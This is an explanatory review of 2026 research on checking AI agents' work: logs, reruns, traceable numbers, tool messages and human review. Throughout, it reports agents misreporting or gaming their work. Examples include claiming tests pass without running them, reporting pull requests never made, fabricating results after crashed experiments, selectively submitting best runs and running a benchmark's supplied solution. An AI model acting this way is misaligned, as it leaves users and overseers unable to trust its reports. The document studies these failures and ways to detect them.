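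A log also has to be complete. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of 20 runs will average about 1.9 points above the true level. The record of that run would be genuine, but a reader would need the records of the other 19 to see that selection had inflated the score.

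Logs can show faults that are not visible in a correct final answer. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry records, the final answer passed its own check in 123 of 216 failed runs. *AgentSpy* (2026) found two tasks on which an agent ran the solution supplied with the benchmark instead of computing the result.

### Proving that a program ran

A simple way to check a computation done on someone else's machine is to run it on a second machine and compare the results. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from space, sent each piece of work to at least two of them and accepted a result when enough of them agreed. Verifiable computation avoids the second run by having the machine return its output with a proof that is much quicker to check than the program is to run. Producing the proof usually takes a great deal of computation, which has limited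 the method's use.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) lists three ways to show that an agent really used the language model it declared. Special hardware can attest to the code it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about the computation without revealing private data. A zero-knowledge virtual machine can produce such a proof for the model's entire calculation. The paper rates hardware as the strongest option, but most companies that sell access to models don't offer it, and users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

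All of these methods establish at most that running a program $P$ on data $d$ gives the output $P(d)$, not that $P$ was the right program. For example, a proof that a test suite passed is little evidence that an answer meets its constraints if the suite's only test always passes.

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe a less obvious case. An agent asked for the water balance of large river basins drew a convincing figure, and its values differed from the reference by only a few per cent. The figure was wrong because the agent's code ignored how much of each grid cell was land. To see what this does, take two cells of equal size. One is all land and gets 10 millimetres of rain, while the other is 20% land and gets 30. The average over land is

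$$\frac{1 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 30}{1 + 0.2} = 13.3 \text{ millimetres},$$

but a program that ignores the land fractions gives 20. It runs without an error, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that it computed 20. A formal proof that the program meets a faithful specification would have caught the mistake. In the evaluation that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe, restricting agents to a catalogue of validated tools raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%, though there were only seven tasks.

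### Tracing a number to its run

The pH question comes from Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, who gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions and a geochemistry simulator called PHREEQC. For this question, GPT-5.1 answered 2.750. The saved record shows where that number came from:

1. The agent wrote an input file that described the water and the acid. The file also told PHREEQC to write the pH to a second file, in addition to its usual report.
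2. PHREEQC ran once. It printed a pH of 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file.
3. The agent opened only the second file.
4. It cut 2.75065 to 2.750 and chose that option. Rounding would have given 2.751, the correct answer.

The answer was wrong even though the right program ran on the right data and gave the right result. A proof of computation would have shown only that the program produced that result from that data.

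Zhang and colleagues could check thousands of runs in this way because PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input. They reran all 11,007 simulations and compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines. For each question with a numerical answer, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had given it as its answer.

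When the report was a separate file with a table of contents, three GPT models left it unopened 42% to 60% of the time. When rounding and truncation led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated one 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35. Telling the GPT models to round correctly didn't help, but when told to answer from the report, they answered correctly about 99% of the time if they had seen the right value.

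### Why an honest rerun can fail

Few programs are as easy to rerun as PHREEQC, and a rerun can give a different result even if nobody made a mistake.

Many programs make random choices. For example, a program can estimate $\pi$ by scattering 10,000 random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.016, so one run might give 3.13 and the next 3.16. To get the same number again, a reader needs the random seed, the starting value that determines all the program's random choices.

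Training runs with the same seed can give different results on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Processors that divide a long sum differently can therefore produce totals that differ in the last digits, and the difference may grow over millions of training steps.

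The data can also change. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that one of their agents lost access to part of a climate archive during an analysis, substituted another version of the climate model, and logged the change. The log was accurate, but the result no longer described the same set of simulations. They recommend that archives publish versioned data with checksums so that readers can confirm that a file is the one the original analysis used.

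Readers often don't get what they need to rerun a computation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. Twenty (83%) released code, but only nine (38%) released random seeds or execution traces. The survey didn't test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems whose results can be reproduced may be lower than either figure.

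A fair comparison therefore allows for the variation expected between runs, ideally measured by running several seeds. An exact match doesn't prove the analysis is correct either, because the program that ignored the land fractions would give 20 every time.

### How agents describe their own work

Most people who use an agent read its summary and not its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, and on average the message referred to about 9% of the actions. A summary is meant to be short, so this isn't a fault in itself, but it means a reader can't reconstruct the work from the summary.

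Some of the claims were unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes) when it had only inspected existing work.

The study couldn't establish how common unsupported claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but it agreed with human coding on only 56% of a sample of 99. In most of its errors, the model credited the agent with work that wasn't in the log, so the true rate is probably higher. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure.

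The best-known early figure for how often research agents fabricate results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent then running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Often an experiment had crashed, and the agent had written code to generate plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results.

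With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The study is more useful for showing how to detect such results. Human reviewers mostly read the papers and looked for implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing where about 0.5 was expected. A model judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine newer agents each write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. The instructions required every number to trace to a log entry. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

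The 84% failure rate overstates the problem, because a paper failed the check if it missed a single criterion. On average, even the weakest agent met 54% of the integrity criteria. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind the best-performing agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, so they agreed more on the ranking of the companies' agents than on the pass rate.

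### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A reader who learns that a paper failed an integrity check may assume that the agent made up its results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this assumption on the same collection of papers. They chose 256 numbers from 18 of them and compared each with the agent's saved files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not reported results. The other 211 fell into three groups:

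- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run.
- 6 had no source in the files.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, came from the wrong place. The estimate falls to 81% after correcting for the way the sample was drawn. These are some of the mismatches:

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
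|---|---|
| The error of a proposed method | A standard deviation from another experiment |
| The fidelity of a proposed method | The baseline it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three runs | One of the runs |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum circuit | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Two of the researchers independently labelled 48 of the numbers. The first researcher then changed four labels that broke the written rules, each to the label the second had already chosen. After these changes, they agreed on 94% of the numbers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The first researcher also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, and matched only 15 of them. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the study may slightly undercount misattributed numbers.

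These results don't contradict *MLR-Bench*. If an agent responds to a crashed experiment by writing random numbers into a results file under the right label, those numbers will count as traceable. The newer papers seldom failed the criteria most likely to catch this. When the judge checked for hard-coded values, it found them only 1% of the time, so this kind of fabrication may be less common in the newer benchmark. Much more often, the paper misdescribed real work, for instance by claiming ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

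Searching the files for a reported number hardly helps, because misattributed numbers are there too. Such a search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model:

1. Find every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. Score each match by how well the words in its label match the words around the number in the paper.
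3. Do the same for ten nearby wrong numbers.
4. Certify the original number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

With $C$ for the set of words around the number and $E$ for the words in the label, the score is

$$\frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E| \cdot |C|}}.$$

One paper gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A results file contains 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, a match that scores 0.38. Nearby numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, score lower, so the checker certifies the claim. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the checker doesn't certify that result.

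The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, of which 78 were traceable and seven were unsupported. A language model given the same evidence accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted and that hadn't been used to tune the checker, 51 were traceable. But the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are traceable, so an uncertified number is better treated as unchecked than as wrong.

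Across 99 of the papers, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of those from OpenAI's other agent, and 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. These gaps probably overstate the difference in honesty. The checker misses two-thirds of traceable numbers, so it could certify 76% of an agent's numbers only if that agent's files were unusually easy to match. Clear labels in result files make numbers easier to check, and inserting values into the paper directly from those files would prevent many of the errors.

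### What a tool's message leaves out

An agent can report a tool's message accurately and still mislead the user. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool returned at most 20, and its message began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent couldn't see the limit, and a signed receipt would have confirmed only that the tool sent that message.

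Jeffries collected 1,200 answers from three models. Each model saw the same search results with either the incomplete message or a fuller one. For the year 1920, the fuller message gave the total of 4,772 and warned that the list was incomplete. The main results cover 960 of the answers:

| What the original message left out | Unsupported claims with the original message | With the fuller message |
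|---|---|---|
| Part of a long document had not been searched | 100% | 8% |
| There were more matches than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| An ID number belonged to a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The fuller message barely helped with ID numbers. Users asked for the ID of a scanned page, but the agents kept giving the document's ID, even when the message labelled it as a document ID. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce this distinction, for example by rejecting the wrong kind of ID.

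Jeffries also wrote false answers and asked three models to check them against the messages. For the first three omissions, the models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the original messages and rejected them all 90 times with the fuller ones. For the ID numbers, the fuller messages reduced acceptances only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

The checkers had reason to accept those answers, because the original messages seemed to support them. In another test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written themselves and varied both the question and the evidence. With only the original message, the checkers accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. When they also had the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct.

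The cases came from faults that Jeffries already knew about, so these rates don't show how often tools mislead agents in general. The agents also couldn't run another search, which they can do in normal use. Some of the fuller messages included both facts and instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Finding such omissions requires comparing a tool's message with what its code does. Jeffries had coding agents make this comparison for two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and they found an omission in each. An OpenClaw tool that searched only recent messages reported older ones as "not found", and the project's maintainers have accepted a fix.

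## How models and people use the result of a check

The checkers in Jeffries's experiments accepted false answers because they lacked the facts. Even a checker that has the facts and reaches the right verdict can be useless if whoever decides what happens to the answer ignores the verdict.

### Models that adopt answers they have rejected

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models do this. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in eight domains ranging from arithmetic and logic to genetics and quantum mechanics. They set each problem as three separate tasks. For generation, the model saw only the problem. For checking, it also saw a candidate answer and had to judge it. For use, a user or a tool suggested the same candidate and the model had to solve the original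 problem. This gives three rates:

$$G = \Pr(\text{the model solves the problem with no candidate}),$$
$$C = \Pr(\text{it judges a candidate correctly}),$$
$$U = \Pr(\text{it adopts a suggested candidate}).$$

Kawada and Kellis report $U$ separately for correct candidates ($U^+$) and wrong ones ($U^-$). If a model acted on its checks, a high $C$ would go with a low $U^-$.

The logic problems are satisfiability problems. One has eight variables and 16 clauses, and the suggested solution makes $x_1$ to $x_4$ true and $x_5$ to $x_8$ false. One of the clauses is

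$$\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_8.$$

Since $x_2$ and $x_4$ are true and $x_8$ is false, all three parts of the clause are false, so the suggestion is wrong. Checking every clause takes at most 48 such lookups. Finding a solution is harder. Making $x_8$ true would satisfy this clause but violate another, $\lnot x_4 \lor x_5 \lor \lnot x_8$, and the nearest valid solution differs from the suggestion in three variables.

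When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments, and the twelfth rejected 73%. But when a user or tool suggested the assignments, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected nearly all of the 2,287 invalid assignments it judged and adopted every one it had rejected.

These figures probably overstate the problem. In the use task, the prompts required the models to give a value for every variable and nothing else, so they could neither show their working nor abstain. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the problems unaided, so it rarely had a correct answer to give instead of the candidate. When the models had to judge a whole assignment in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance, so most of them may have been unable to check an assignment without showing their working. The checking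 task also ran separately, so no model could see that it had rejected the candidate when it adopted it.

Results from the physics and biology tasks help resolve some of these doubts. On those tasks, the models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong candidates they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations where the checks were informative. Kawada and Kellis also ran trials in which the models could work before answering. Ten of the twelve models barely did, each using a median of at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens allowed. Gemma-4-31B did use the space, and it adopted 93% of wrong candidates when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was shortest, and 21% when its working was longest.

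A model's internal activity can indicate that a candidate answer fails a test without that information affecting what the model does. In arithmetic, a wrong last digit is enough to reject a candidate. The researchers could tell from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity whether a candidate had the right last digit 84% of the time, but pushing the activity in the corresponding direction didn't change the model's answers. In Gemma-4-E4B, though, a similar push raised acceptance from 37% to 53%.

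A model's verdict after answering is also poor evidence that a check determined its answer. Llama called the suggested value correct on 58 of 60 problems before it answered. When the researchers altered its activity so that it no longer gave any of the suggested values, it called all 60 incorrect after answering, in line with its changed answers.

### Why a likely mistake is persuasive

Suppose a model has to calculate $4 \times 28 + 15$, which is 127, and a tool reports 137. Checking only the last digit won't catch the error, because both numbers end in 7. The model is especially likely to accept 137 if it tends to make the same mistake by itself.

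Kawada and Kellis describe this with a formula. Let $q(v)$ and $q(t)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the suggested value and the true one before it sees the suggestion, and $p(v)$ and $p(t)$ the probabilities afterwards. Then

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(t)} = k \left(\frac{q(v)}{q(t)}\right)^{w},$$

where $k$ is the strength of the suggestion and $w$ is the weight of the model's earlier view. In arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65.

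As an invented example, let $w = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, and suppose the model gives the truth a probability of 20%. If the tool suggests a wrong value that already had 40%, the ratio becomes $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$, and the model strongly favors the wrong value. If it suggests one that had 0.4%, the ratio is $4\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.57$, and the model still favors the truth. In actual measurements, Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but similar wrong values only 6% of the time.

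A model can reasonably give more credence to a suggestion that already seemed likely. By Bayes' rule $w$ should be 1, so the models gave their earlier views too little weight. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

Models also adopted wrong values more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed" the number than when the user said they believed it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Anyone can type those words, so Kawada and Kellis recommend authenticating tool results outside the text the model reads.

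### When outside code has the last word

None of these trials tested a system in which outside code enforces the result of the check. A short program that evaluates the 16 clauses can block every invalid assignment, even one the model would adopt. The model's behaviour would still affect how often the user gets an answer.

Models' tendency to defer to outside evidence can even help in such a system. In the chemistry experiments by Polat and colleagues, models given the right reference value corrected about 97% of the wrong formulas that the software had detected. Kawada and Kellis conclude that where a system requires a check, the result should reliably affect the final action. The most obvious way to ensure this is with code. A prompt that tells a model to check its answer first leaves the decision to the model.

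### How reviewers' mistakes add up

Code can't enforce a check that only a person can carry out, and people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues treat the review of a model's claim as an interactive proof in which the human checker may make mistakes, using a conference schedule as an example.

Only some of the organizer's questions count as checks. Asking why the keynote is at ten may show where to look next, but even a good reply doesn't rule out conflicts in the schedule. Lee gives the keynote and also sits on a panel, so the two sessions must not overlap. Comparing their times counts as a check if the organizer drew that requirement at random. If the half-hour keynote starts at 10:00 and the panel starts at 10:15, a correctly performed check will fail regardless of any explanation.

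Let $q$ be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest chance that the organizer does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

In the earlier example of 20 requirements with one violated, $q$ is 0.95, and a perfect organizer needs 59 passed checks to meet a 5% target. If $c$ is 0.9, $\bar{q}$ is 0.955 and the organizer needs 66.

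Mistakes in checking also threaten good schedules. Under the model, a good schedule is guaranteed acceptance only if the organizer carries out every check correctly. An organizer who errs once in ten checks needs 66 of them, and the chance of getting them all right is $0.9^{66}$, or about 0.1%. An organizer who errs once in a thousand checks would need 59 and have a 94% chance of making no mistakes. The organizer can still choose some questions on a hunch, but if only half the questions are drawn at random from the list, the review needs about twice as many.

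Smaller checks can help if people do them more reliably. In a calculation by Zhang and colleagues, a person checks a matrix product either by multiplying the matrices directly or by running five of Freivalds' randomized tests, with the same total effort. The chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with direct multiplication, because the person may slip, and at most 3.3% with the five tests. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the rates of human error. If they halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it also meets their 5% target for accepting a wrong product.

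The general idea was tested only with language models as both answerer and checker, and the checker ran no prescribed checks. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong initial answers and only 25% of correct ones. Questioning seems to help only when the checker has enough knowledge to recognise a bad reply.

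### What helps people catch wrong answers

Experiments suggest that the source itself is more useful to people than an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers about a document using either the PDF alone, passages that a search program had found in it, or a language model's explanation. The passages and the explanations both made them faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages worked well for simple checks. For complex checks, using the whole document may be more accurate, presumably because a few passages can leave out something important.

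*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for fact-checking. Participants considered the evidence most important, whether or not they also had an explanation. They engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer than when the answer only linked to it. Explanations were somewhat useful as signs of where the system might be unreliable.

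A citation helps only the readers who open it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

Dividing the work among reviewers can produce unreliable results. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Checking requirements drawn at random from a list avoids part of this problem, because each requirement makes sense without the rest.

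An explanation can't help or mislead people much if they already know the answer, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could follow the explanations but had no means of verifying the answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured noticing an error separately from correcting it. Participants classified answers as right or wrong, then gave feedback on the faulty step, and the researchers recorded whether the model's next answer was correct.

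None of these experiments gave people a certificate such as a factorization. Certificates might work better than explanations, because people can multiply the factors and get a definite result instead of judging whether an argument seems right. They still wouldn't help readers who don't do the multiplication. Software can do it for them, but then they have to trust the software.

### After a failed or missing check

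When a check fails or is missing, a system can reject the answer, try again, decline to answer, or answer with a stated qualification. The right choice depends mostly on whether the check failed or was never run.

If Lee's two sessions overlap, the schedule is wrong. The system should reject it and can include the reason when it requests another attempt. But if nobody recorded when Lee is available on Tuesday, the check can't run. The system then has no grounds to call the schedule wrong, and a new schedule would probably depend on the same missing information. Abstaining would withhold a schedule that meets the other 19 requirements. It seems most useful to give the organizer the schedule and say that Lee's availability on Tuesday is unconfirmed, since the organizer can confirm it with a phone call.

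Retrying is safe with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, but otherwise the risk grows with each attempt. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and the model can't solve a particular problem. If its attempts fail independently, the chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

To keep the total risk of accepting a wrong answer to 5%, a system that allows 20 attempts needs a checker that accepts at most 0.25% of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim, so it doesn't limit the total risk across revised answers, each of which starts a new review.

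Retries also need a stopping rule. When Kawada and Kellis suggested a solution to a system of linear equations, Llama-3.1-70B ran out of space before giving an answer in about 13% of trials. In most of these runs, the model largely repeated a cycle of calculating, checking and starting again.

A qualification helps only if it tells the reader what remains unchecked. "This may contain errors" applies to every answer and doesn't tell the organizer whom to phone. Even a precise qualification can fail if the reader skips it, so it is a poor choice when the answer triggers an action automatically. In that case, the system should stop and wait for someone to decide.

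### Asserting only with a certificate

In March 2026 Jülich proposed a stricter rule for public systems in high-stakes matters such as law, health and politics. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give the reason. The reason may be that the evidence is missing or doesn't apply to the case, that the calculated bounds are too wide to decide, that the system ran out of time, or that there are valid certificates for both sides.

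In his example, people ask a fictional chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt in awarding oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least \$500,000. At first the records show only that the benefit was worth between \$300,000 and \$800,000, so the chatbot can't say whether it meets the threshold. Later records put the value between \$760,000 and \$840,000, which is above the threshold. A committee also finds that the payments bought favourable terms, and the other requirements are met, so the chatbot may now assert corruption. A citizen can accept all this evidence and still ask who chose \$500,000 and why.

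To deny that the secretary was corrupt, the chatbot would need grounds to rule out every act and payment that could count as corruption. A lack of proof that the secretary was corrupt is not enough. Similarly, showing that a formula has no solution requires ruling out every assignment of values to its variables.

Jülich proves that no system can give a certified yes or no to every question in its scope if no procedure can settle those questions and supply the grounds within the allowed time and records. The reason is that the system would itself be such a procedure. In that case, a system has to give some verdicts without certificates, treat missing proof as disproof, drop the hard questions from its scope, or sometimes answer "Undetermined", which is the option Jülich prefers. He also warns that a low rate of "Undetermined" may only mean that someone has narrowed the scope.

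One objection to the rule is that it would withhold many useful answers. Suppose a system answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and can certify 40 of its answers, all of them correct. The rule would make it withhold the other 60, of which 57 are correct and three are wrong. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. Jülich would consider this calculation incomplete, because he thinks people are entitled to grounds they can challenge even when a system is usually right.

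He concedes that this approach has drawbacks. A benefits office may face a legal deadline while the system answers "Undetermined", so the office needs a separate rule for what to do in the meantime. Groups with poor records may get that answer more often and wait longer. An "Undetermined" about a named person can sound like an accusation. A certificate may also meet every formal requirement while relying on a corrupt committee's finding.

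The rule seems right for a public verdict on whether someone committed a crime, but too strict for most other requests. Someone choosing between two train routes is better off with a probable answer and a note of what is unconfirmed. Even in high-stakes cases, a system can report what the records establish if it can certify those statements too. Narrower questions would also allow some answers that the rule would otherwise block. It may be impossible to certify that the secretary was never corrupt, but bank records might show that a particular payment never reached him.
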